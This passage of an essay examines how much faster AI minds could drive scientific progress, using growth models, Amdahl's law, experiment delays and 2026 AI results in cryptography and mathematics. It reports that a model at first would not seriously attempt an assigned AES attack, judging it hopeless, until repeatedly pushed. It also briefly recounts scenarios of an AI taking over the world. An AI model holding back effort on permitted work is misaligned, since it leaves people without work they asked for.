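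Hutter also considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not, which is the relevant case for anyone who wants to change the physical world. Such a mind has more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions. But it receives fewer observations per subjective year, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

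## How much progress a subjective year yields

A mind with a million-fold speedup thinks for a thousand subjective years in nine hours, but that does not amount to a thousand years of human progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the number of working researchers at about ten million. Together they do a thousand years of work every 53 minutes. If only the total amount of thinking counted, the single mind would contribute a tenth as much as these researchers. Its advantage is that its thousand years come in sequence, so every thought can build on the one before.

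### Serial depth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this resource "serial causal depth". He concludes that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mostly because there was time for events to happen one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor until others had discovered electricity and shared what they learned. More inventors might have sped up some steps, but they could not have completed them all at once.

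Companies seem to behave as if this were true. Yudkowsky points out that Intel has not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast. He infers that the company expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones its staff are still making. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries from outside the company, which is the same kind of dependence on a larger scale.

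Neurons fire slowly, so brains can perform few serial steps in a given time. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10^12 remarks. A 2013 processor performed a hundred times as many serial steps in a day, though each step, such as a multiplication, was much smaller than a remark.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows how far total labour and serial time can come apart. In its version of October 2027, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher think at 57 times human speed. In one month they do

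330,000 × 57 / 12 ≈ 1.6 million person-years

of work, but no copy lives through more than 57/12 years, or about four years and nine months. A team of a hundred people would need almost 16,000 years to put in as much work. If the research breaks up into independent pieces, the month is worth those 16,000 years to the team. If every step depends on the last, it is worth less than five.

Most research lies somewhere in between, and the evidence about where is poor. Yudkowsky's example is the 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World". More than 50,000 people took part over the internet, with 5,000 typically voting on each move and several strong young players advising. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and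 noted that this substantially weakens the evidence.

Yudkowsky also thinks that science as a whole gains very little from extra scientists. Their number rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet in his judgement the years from 1970 to 2010 brought no more change than those from 1930 to 1970. One possible explanation is that discoveries have to build on one another and the best people are already working on the next ones, in which case a crowd of AI copies would do no better. Another is that science may be slowed by human institutions, such as funding committees, or by established scientists who never give up a wrong theory. Copies of an AI might avoid much of that, and they might also share whole states of mind, whereas members of the World team could only post comments. He leans towards the second explanation, though he admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

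### A model of harder ideas and crowded fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse put numbers on both problems with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

(dA/dt) / A = α S^λ A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The left side is the yearly growth rate of technology. S is research effort, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

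The exponent λ accounts for crowding, which occurs when some of the extra researchers duplicate work that others are doing. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so doubling the number raises the pace by a factor of 1.7, and a hundredfold increase raises it by a factor of 32. With this value, the month in *AI 2027* yields as much progress as the hundred-person team would make in about 2,100 years.

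The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. At β = 2.4, every doubling of A cuts the progress from a given effort to about a fifth. This estimate of β comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the world's effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. The value of λ is closer to an assumption, because the historical data do not clearly separate crowding from harder ideas. With λ at 1, the same data give a β of 3.1.

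If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has, technology's growth rate settles at λ × 4% / β, or 1.25% a year. Without the extra researchers, progress would slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat 1.25% as the ordinary pace and define a "century" of progress as a hundred years of growth at that rate.

If AI effort catches up with human effort and then grows fivefold a year for ten years, it increases by a factor of about 10^7. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this their conservative scenario because it assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. In the long run, the growth rate of technology (A) is proportional to the growth rate of research effort (S). Fivefold a year is a continuous growth rate of 161%, about 40 times the usual 4%, so technology eventually advances 40 times as fast as now. A full decade at that pace would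 yield 400 years of progress at today's rate, but the total is lower because effort starts at the human level and progress takes a few years to accelerate. They calculate that A ends the decade about 50 times higher, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace.

It is possible to check this by hand. Set A to 1 at the start, when it grows by 1.25% a year, and write k for the growth rate of effort, here 1.61. The solution is

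A(t)^β = 1 + 0.0125 β (e^(λkt) − 1) / (λk).

After ten years, A^2.4 is about 4,400, so A is about 33 and the decade is worth 280 years. Solving the equation in one-year steps gives an A of 49 instead, so the published figure probably comes from a calculation of that kind. Either way, the decade is worth far more than a century, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse find a 600-fold increase in effort would be enough.

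The estimate could even be too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent crowding comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI do not get worse as their number rises, so λ might be closer to 1 for them.

The rate at which ideas get harder to find also varies by field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss a quantity r, which is λ/β in the notation above. It matters most when research improves the researchers themselves. If r is greater than 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is less than 1, the process fades. The figures above give r = 0.31 for the whole economy, while Chan and colleagues quote central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9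 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after AI took over AI research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress in AI would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. They warn that the data are limited. The estimates also cover only AI software, and a field such as materials science may have a β closer to that of the economy.

### When extra researchers have nothing to do

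The result of 300 years rests on a long extrapolation. The historical record covers a twentyfold increase in researchers, and the scenario assumes that the same λ still applies after a ten-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose that researchers take on the work that is easiest to divide first. As more arrive, what remains is harder to divide, until almost the only thing left to do is to wait for experiments that have to happen in order. The growth rate of technology might then rise only with the logarithm of effort:

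growth rate of A = θ ln S.

They set today's growth rate at 1.5% and choose the units of S so that a small increase in researchers has the same effect today as in the first model. Multiplying research effort, S, by ten million adds 16.1 to its logarithm, which starts at 1.33, and growth rises to 19.6% a year, 13 times the present rate.

Growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year, and the decade yields about 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the rising difficulty of ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that including it means the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. They still think a century more likely than not, partly because AI researchers could get much more out of each experiment and existing data. As it stands, the logarithmic equation does not fit the past, because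 it implies negative growth for a workforce a twentieth of today's size, as in 1930. No data cover a ten-million-fold increase either, so estimating how severe the crowding would become means judging what useful work would be left for the ten-millionth copy.

### Speeding up everything at once

Both equations treat S as a number of workers. If instead everything in the research world runs s times faster, including the laboratories, the suppliers and the training of new researchers, then every rate in the equation is multiplied by s. The solution is the old one with st in place of t, so the same history takes place in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise say that if every process since 1925 had sped up equally, the same events would have come sooner.

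A hundredfold speedup of everything gives a hundred years of progress in one. Diminishing returns don't change this, because they depend on how much people already know, not on the date. This is the precise version of the reply to the objection from chess, that progress measured in years already includes diminishing returns. A speedup also avoids the penalty for crowding, which is why a hundredfold increase in staff raises the pace only 32-fold.

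But "everything" is a strong condition, which plainly fails for experiments and can also fail for the workforce. The ordinary pace of progress depends on the number of researchers growing by 4% every year. If a civilisation of fast minds keeps the same number of researchers and nothing else holds it back, the first model gives A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03y after y subjective years. That equals ln(1 + 0.03y) / 0.03 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

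| Subjective years with a fixed workforce | Equivalent years of progress at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|
| 100 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 114 |
| 10,000 | 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 344 |

So the logarithmic relationship from chess does apply here, and it severely limits progress. Yudkowsky describes a similar case, the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that invests work w in improving itself gets back only log(w) and soon stalls.

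The table makes the prospects for fast minds look worse than they are, because humanity could not keep up the ordinary pace for a thousand years either. Growth of 4% for that long would multiply the number of researchers by about 10^17. A forecaster who says some technology is "a thousand years away" may have extended the present pace, or may expect the number of scientists to level off. If the forecaster expects it to level off, the slowdown is already in the forecast, and dividing by s is fair. If the forecaster has extended the present pace, the number of fast minds would also have to grow. That is much easier for software than for people, though it brings the crowding back.

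### Vinge's dog

All of this measures AI work in units of human work, but a mind can be fast and still be unable to do human work. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this problem in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that popularized the idea of a singularity. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from a "strong" kind that is better in some deeper way. He asked readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind, and wondered whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever produce a human insight.

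A dog that thought a million times faster presumably still couldn't reach a goal that needs human concepts, because its W for that goal is infinite and stays infinite when divided by a million. The objection to fast AI is that some future technologies may be beyond humans in the same way that algebra is beyond dogs. An AI that thinks as we do, only faster, would then make no progress toward them, even over millennia of subjective time.

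Yudkowsky finds weak the reply that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. This idea appears in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* as the "General Intelligence Theorem", which holds that a mind at the human level can think anything thinkable and could only ever use more speed. But some people never manage to learn linear algebra. With endless patience and paper, such a person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand, one rule at a time, and still not understand linear algebra.

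He concedes that every future technology we can now imagine seems to lie within human powers of abstraction, but he does not regard this as strong evidence, since we could hardly imagine technologies that didn't. The concession still carries some weight for the technologies in dispute here, because people have described molecular manufacturing and Dyson swarms in some detail, so humans can at least understand the goals. Reaching them could still require an idea that no human-level mind would have. In that case a better mind would be needed, and the time to the technology would depend on how soon someone builds one.

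### Cut off from everyone else

Vinge also worried that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. Even a brilliant researcher might stop having new ideas long before a thousand years had passed.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, extends the worry to groups. Its example is a chamber in the cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z* where people live through a year while one day passes outside, a speedup of 365, somewhat above the 225 of OpenAI's fast service. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. Researchers inside can't order a missing part or write to the one person who knows the answer. They pursue ideas that lead nowhere, make small mistakes that ruin months of work, and reinvent what another field already knows. Taking colleagues along helps a little, but small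 groups tend to convince themselves of wrong ideas. In Gwern's opinion, academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste the time.

Gwern does not think the conclusion applies to software. An emulated mind can use the internet throughout, even if a page that loads in one second takes six subjective minutes. When it has to wait, it can switch to another task or slow itself down. It doesn't age, so it could earn twelve doctorates without using up its best years, and it doesn't need to stockpile food or spare parts. Gwern suggests that critics who see little use in fast thinking are picturing an AI locked in the chamber.

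These replies work well at a speedup of 365 and less well at a million, where a page that loads in one second takes eleven and a half subjective days and a colleague's answer that takes an hour arrives after 114 years. At such speeds, a fast mind could practically converse only with other fast minds. Yudkowsky accepts this, and suggests replacing the image of a lone spirit inside a statue with a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access". How well that civilisation would do depends on whether its members differ from one another. A million copies of one model might all share the same blind spot, and anyone outside would be too slow to point it out.

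### Two years of review and sixty hours of search

Mathematics and cryptography are the best places to test these arguments because they need almost no experiments. With N and B close to zero, the formula for the wait reduces to T = W/s, so a result found in a known time T needed at most sT of serial work. In 2026, AI systems produced enough results to try this out.

One of them concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular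 grid of points on which the scheme's security is based. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but they hadn't established whether anyone could find one in HAWK. For the smallest version of the scheme, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38.

Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio is not a speedup, because the reviewers had other work and other candidates to examine besides this symmetry. The 60 hours do put a ceiling on W. At the ordinary speed of about 54 tokens a second, a model reasons some 16 times faster than a person speaks, so in 60 hours it could do at most 970 hours of serial thought, or half a working year. At the 225-fold speedup of the fastest service, it could do almost seven working years. Anthropic does not give the model's speed, but the ordinary one is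 more likely. Starting from what they already knew, experts could probably have found the flaw with a few months of thought, and it went unnoticed for two years because nobody had spent those months on it.

The same work bears on the objection about isolated groups, because it shows that copies of one model can sometimes correct each other. Several copies worked on HAWK together, and two of them took up the decisive idea. The first soon rejected it as infeasible, but the second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The model did less well in a second project, where Anthropic asked it to improve the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the first runs it would not seriously try, because so many people had already studied the cipher. It started to look for new ideas only after a researcher told it that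 models tend to think the task impossible, and over the following days the researcher had to send it back to the hard problem several more times. Without this prompting, it might have made no progress even in a subjective century.

It made the attack between 200 and 800 times faster after about a week and a billion tokens of output. At the rate of inner speech assumed earlier, a billion tokens is about 42 working years of thought. A single copy at ordinary speed could have produced only about a thirtieth of those tokens in a week, so most of the thinking must have happened in parallel.

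### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest result of the year is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

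Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecasting site Metaculus had put the date in the 2040s as recently as July.

The final stretch took 41 days, according to Alpöge's own timeline, which Mowshowitz cites. It runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November. In that time, a model could do about eight working years of serial thought at ordinary speeds, or about 110 at the speed of the fastest service. The true figure must be lower still, since some of the steps went through Alpöge, who thinks at human speed.

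However, those 41 days cover only the last part of the work. The proof draws on much mathematics that did not exist in 1859, and other AI results came shortly before it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026) mentions one that had already confined the zeros to a narrower strip around the line where Riemann expected them. Serial depth would lead one to expect this reliance on earlier results. For most of the 167 years the proof was probably out of reach for anybody, and by the autumn of 2026 it was a few subjective decades away at most. By then Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had written more than 900 pages towards a separate proof, though by his own account it still has serious problems.

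It is harder to say how much fast thinking contributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and believes that the AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's letter partly supports him. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simple setting, and he found the right place to apply them. He writes that Claude far outpaced him from there. As the blog Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), he has not disclosed how much computing power the work took. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much parallel labour went into the 41 days.

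For the wider argument, the failed forecasts may matter more than the proof. Mathematicians know their own field better than anyone knows the future of nanotechnology, yet their guesses about its most famous problem were off by decades. We should therefore have little confidence in an estimate that some technology needs 10,000 years of thought, or that it needs ten. This evidence may be biased, because the problems AI has solved are naturally the ones with a small W. The 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October could just be what many copies found by trying everything within reach. This bias is less likely for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it as the problem to watch for decades beforehand, as noted by Yudkowsky, whom Williams and Mowshowitz both quote.

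These results are a limited guide to how fast minds would progress in other sciences, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. The computers checked 17 million lines of Lean in a day. The model found the attack on AES in a week, but it came without a formal proof, and two researchers took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. Chan and colleagues argue that ease of checking also matters for training. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from millions of their own attempts because a machine can mark each one immediately, while in fields such as biology the feedback may have to come from slower, more expensive tests in the real world.

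## How long experiments take when thinking is fast

Outside mathematics, researchers spend much of their time waiting for cells to grow, reactions to finish or machines to come free. Thinking faster does not shorten these waits unless the thinker also finds a quicker way to run the experiment. Kevin Kelly based his case against a sudden technological leap on this point in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay on The Technium. He uses the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems.

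Kelly was answering a scenario popular among people who expected a singularity. In it, a newly superhuman AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argued that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading everything published about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer model of a cell could run faster than the cell, but somebody would still have to check the model against real cells, which run at their normal speed.

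He expected machines to become as smart as people and probably smarter, and he hoped they would speed up discovery significantly, but he denied that the results would come within days or even a year. His argument combines a claim about N, that existing data cannot replace most experiments, with a claim about τ, that each experiment takes its own calendar time. The claim about τ is easier to examine, because one can look at which steps of an experiment take up the time.

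### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time at human speed, and a fraction f of that time cannot speed up. A mind with speedup s gets through everything else s times faster, so the project now takes f + (1 − f)/s. The gain is

G = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

As s grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so G never exceeds 1/f. This ceiling is the exact form of Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors.

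If f is 10%, a mind ten times faster than a human finishes the project 5.3 times as fast. The speedup is about 9.2 at s = 100, about 9.9 at s = 1,000, and still just under 10 at s = 1,000,000. A project that takes humans ten years would therefore take at least one year, however fast the mind.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* illustrates the limit with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, making the trip 2.5 times faster. No vehicle could make it more than three times faster, because the hour in the shop would remain.

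In the formula for the wait, f is (Nτ + B) / (W + Nτ + B), the share of the human timetable spent on experiments and construction. In the earlier example this was 15 years out of 10,015, which allows a speedup of at most about 670 times. But if a technology would take humans a thousand years, and experiments and construction make up a tenth of that, even an infinitely fast mind would need a century. Nobody has measured f for a technology that does not exist yet.

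We can at least calculate the f that a forecast implies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He assumes AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, a tenfold gain implies an f of about 9%.

Amodei thinks experiments take so little of the time because many great discoveries in biology could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used as a general tool for editing genes. He concludes that such discoveries mostly had to wait for talented people to make the connection. Some of those 25 years went into experiments establishing what CRISPR does in bacteria, so the example does not show that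 f was zero.

### What sets the length of a wait

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but whether it is fixed depends on what causes the delay. The table gives an example of each main cause and shows how much subjective time would pass for a mind sped up 225-fold, as estimated for OpenAI's fast service, and for one sped up a million-fold.

| Cause | Example | Calendar time | At s = 225 | At s = 1,000,000 |
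|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Radio signal to the Moon and back | 2.6 seconds | 10 minutes | 30 days |
| Biological growth | Division of a human cell | 1 day | 7 months | 2,700 years |
| Slow methods | Copying DNA and inserting it into cells | up to 1 week | 4 years | 19,000 years |
| Queues and money | Extra delay in a busy laboratory | 10 hours | 3 months | 1,100 years |
| Rules | Public notice before a US drug advisory meeting | 15 days | 9 years | 41,000 years |

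Physical law is the firmest of these, but it often allows a different, faster experiment. Genewein and colleagues list the rates of chemical reactions and the speed at which machines can move mass among the delays that digital thinking does not remove. A chemist cannot change the law that sets a reaction's rate, but can speed up most reactions by warming them, and can use a small sample, which takes less time to heat, mix and move than a large one.

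Researchers can also shorten some of the time cells take to grow. Niko McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, notes that the standard laboratory bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in the best conditions. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt marsh bacterium, takes 9.4 minutes. Growing a billion cells from one takes about 30 doublings, which is ten hours for *E. coli* and under five for *Vibrio*. A more sensitive instrument might save even more time. If it could read the result from a thousand cells, *E. coli* would need only ten doublings, or just over three hours.

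In cases like this, biologists are waiting for enough material to measure, and a better instrument can shorten the wait. It helps much less when the experiment studies the slow process itself. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades and ageing over a lifetime, so trials of treatments for ageing are especially hard to speed up.

A fast thinker can save more time when the existing methods are slow. McCarty explains that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week because it involves several steps, each lasting a few hours to a day. A machine that didn't pause between steps would save some of that time, and a method that skipped the living cells would save more. But some laboratory delays have causes that nobody thought to look for. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose group spent six months finding out that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one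 of its experiments. A fast mind might have suspected the gasket on the first day, but only if its sensors could detect the oily film on the liquid.

Money shortens queues more than thought does, though a clever schedule helps. Neither changes rules very quickly, because the people who change them think at human speed. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine was almost a month after the company announced its trial results. An AI could have prepared the paperwork within minutes and still have waited for most of that month.

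Amodei groups the obstacles differently, as five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical law. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots helps little once there are no planes left. Complexity has the least to do with waiting. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow so fast that even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.

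Amodei expects slow experiments to hold a powerful AI back severely at first, and less as it finds ways around several of these limits. For example, an AI might at first need live animals for an experiment, and later develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. His view seems right, but the AI would have to develop each new method while the old delays still applied.

### Laboratories that close at night

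Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* presents the dispute as a series of points and counterpoints. The first is that sensors and mechanical hands have improved more slowly than computers, so researchers who sped up along with their chips would soon spend most of their time watching clumsy robots carry out experiments. Some sciences are already close to this position, and he writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer would probably just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time.

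He counters that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, they would be kept running while the researchers slept, as they are in astronomy and particle physics. He infers that the human brain is the slowest component in most fields.

The inference is good for people at their present speed, but weaker for much faster thinkers. A laboratory open 40 hours a week uses its instruments at most 24% of the time, so working around the clock would give a gain of about four. The gain could be larger if the instruments also stand idle for much of the day. But incubators already stay on when everyone goes home, and the cells inside them keep growing. Laboratory closing hours therefore suggest that existing instruments could support a fourfold or perhaps tenfold speedup, but they are little evidence about a thousandfold one.

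Yudkowsky also argues that nobody has had much reason to build very fast instruments, since slow human brains would still have held up the work. Once instruments became the bottleneck, a rational investor would fund them first. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, offers the Second World War as a precedent. With more money, more scientists and stronger motivation, the countries at war produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. Its guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war, which may be too high because work on radar and jet engines had begun in the 1930s. Still, if the guess is roughly right, peacetime experiments ran much slower than physics allowed.

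Yudkowsky then counters his own point by noting that new instruments take much longer to build than new software takes to write, so an AI could still have to wait for them. He compares this to the delayed neutrons in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Most were released immediately, but about 0.6% came later, from the decay of fission products. The reaction would have died out without these delayed neutrons, so they limited its growth, and it doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that needs new instruments before it can improve further would be limited by how fast they can be built, even if they accounted for only a small part of the work.

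The last step in the argument is a possible way around slow experiments. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon, and with it much faster tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and nanotechnology has not followed. This is only slight evidence against him, because he was imagining a far more capable mind, but it does suggest that predicting structure was not the only obstacle. McCarty points out that biologists still cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it.

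### Twenty thousand years for a parcel

Yudkowsky also made a joke about the waiting. In a footnote, an AI that has taken over the world in four days complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its custom-ordered proteins. The implied speedup is

s = 20,000 × 365.25 / 4 ≈ 1.8 million.

The same paper mentions laboratories that take 72 hours to deliver made-to-order peptides, which are short chains of the same building blocks as proteins. At this speedup, one delivery would take 15,000 subjective years.

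Amdahl's law is easy to misapply, as the joke shows. The AI spends nearly all of its subjective time waiting, and thinking faster would gain it almost nothing, yet for everyone outside it finishes within a week. Knowing that a fast mind would mostly be waiting is not enough to conclude that it would take long by the calendar, because that depends on the total length of the waits.

The four days allow time for only one order. If the AI has to try 50 designs, each depending on the result of the last, deliveries alone take 150 days. With 500 designs, they take four years. Kelly and Yudkowsky expect very different numbers of rounds, so they could disagree about the outcome even if they agreed on every fact about couriers and cells.

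### Fitting more tests into one round

An experimenter who dislikes waiting can run many tests at once. Suppose a researcher wants to know the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a millionth of the possible range. With one test per round, each result halves the range, and 20 rounds are enough. With p tests at evenly spaced doses, each round divides the range by p + 1, so to narrow it by a factor M takes

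N = ln M / ln(p + 1)

rounds. With 999 tests at a time, two rounds do the work of 20. The price is 1,998 tests instead of 20, so the method exchanges money for time.

Combining tests can save both. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A researcher can number the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one round of ten tests, the pattern of mixtures that killed the bacterium gives the compound's number. Real compounds interact and real tests have errors, so the pattern would be harder to read. The If Anyone Builds It page argues that combining tests is still worthwhile for a fast mind, because untangling a messy result takes it much less time than waiting for another round.

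The page lists several other remedies. A fast thinker might find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable ones side by side. It might order one bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs instead of ordering each drug separately, or design bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that it does not have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. It might also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. As an example, the page says the builders of the GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. People already behave this way when experiments are expensive. Programmers try things constantly because a failure does little harm, whereas the designers of a space probe pack it with as many experiments as it can carry and with equipment they can repurpose from Earth.

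These examples are plausible, though a bacterium controlled by radio would need many rounds of experiment to develop. All the methods work best when the experimenter knows in advance what to vary. Extra tests in the first round may not help if researchers need the result of one experiment to find the next question, or to build the instrument that can answer it. Amodei accepts that many experiments have to come in sequence, but thinks that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. If so, researchers could pursue them at the same time. That would help biology as a whole more than it would help any single goal that needs a long chain of discoveries.

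The main historical evidence on the If Anyone Builds It page is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all the DNA in a human cell. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they mapped it at least five and a half times as fast in those two years as in the 11 before.

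That is good evidence that people improve a slow method when a large project depends on it. It is weaker evidence that such improvements save much calendar time, since the whole effort took 13 years instead of 15. The larger gains came afterwards. McCarty reports that the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, halving about every 14 months. The cost of making DNA fell about 200-fold over a similar period but has not fallen since 2020. Reading DNA was also unusually well suited to this kind of improvement, because researchers knew what the result should look like and could divide the genome into pieces.

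### How far thought can stand in for equipment

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow a huge AI workforce down. They reply that thinking would become so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results. At first, AI scientists might direct people to run more experiments, often in parallel, and later robots could take over. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while particle physics made no progress. This supports their forecast of a century of progress in a decade, but rapid progress in mathematics does not complete a technology whose development depends on how fast cells grow.

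They also put the effect of equipment into a formula. Research effort, S, combines thinking, C, with physical labour and capital, P:

S = C^0.7 P^0.3.

The 0.7 reflects labour's share of US research spending, about 70%. The model of progress raises S to the power of 0.75 to allow for crowding. If P stays fixed, the initial pace of progress therefore rises with C^0.525, and a tenfold increase in pace takes 80 times as much thinking. Without the need for equipment, it would take only 22 times as much.

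In this model, a millionfold increase in thinking would raise the pace about 1,400 times before ideas became harder to find, even with no new equipment. If experiments instead took 30% of the time and could not speed up, Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 3.3 times. The results differ so much because more thinking can always make up for missing equipment in the model, but never can under Amdahl's law. The truth presumably lies between them and varies by field. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponent describes how laboratories divide their budgets today, which is weak evidence for what a laboratory would do with a million times as much thinking and the same equipment.

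Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind put more weight on the delays. They write that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed must carry out "larger and larger experiments" and wait for the outcomes. They think this applies most strongly to physical experiments, but also to simulations to a lesser degree. In AI research itself, people often wait days for a machine learning result. Particle physics has moved from tabletop apparatus to colliders many kilometres long. If experiments grow like this as a field matures, τ could rise even as the methods improve.

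### A laboratory run by GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston, a project that gives direct evidence of how long a round takes. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, in which the protein-making machinery of broken-up bacteria works in a test tube. This method removes one of the delays in the table, the wait for engineered cells to grow.

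In each round, GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients and software checked that the laboratory could make them. Robots then combined the ingredients on plastic plates with 384 small wells, kept them warm, and measured how much protein each well produced. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates and collected almost 150,000 data points. The best mixture cut the cost of a gram of protein to $422, from the previous record low of $698.

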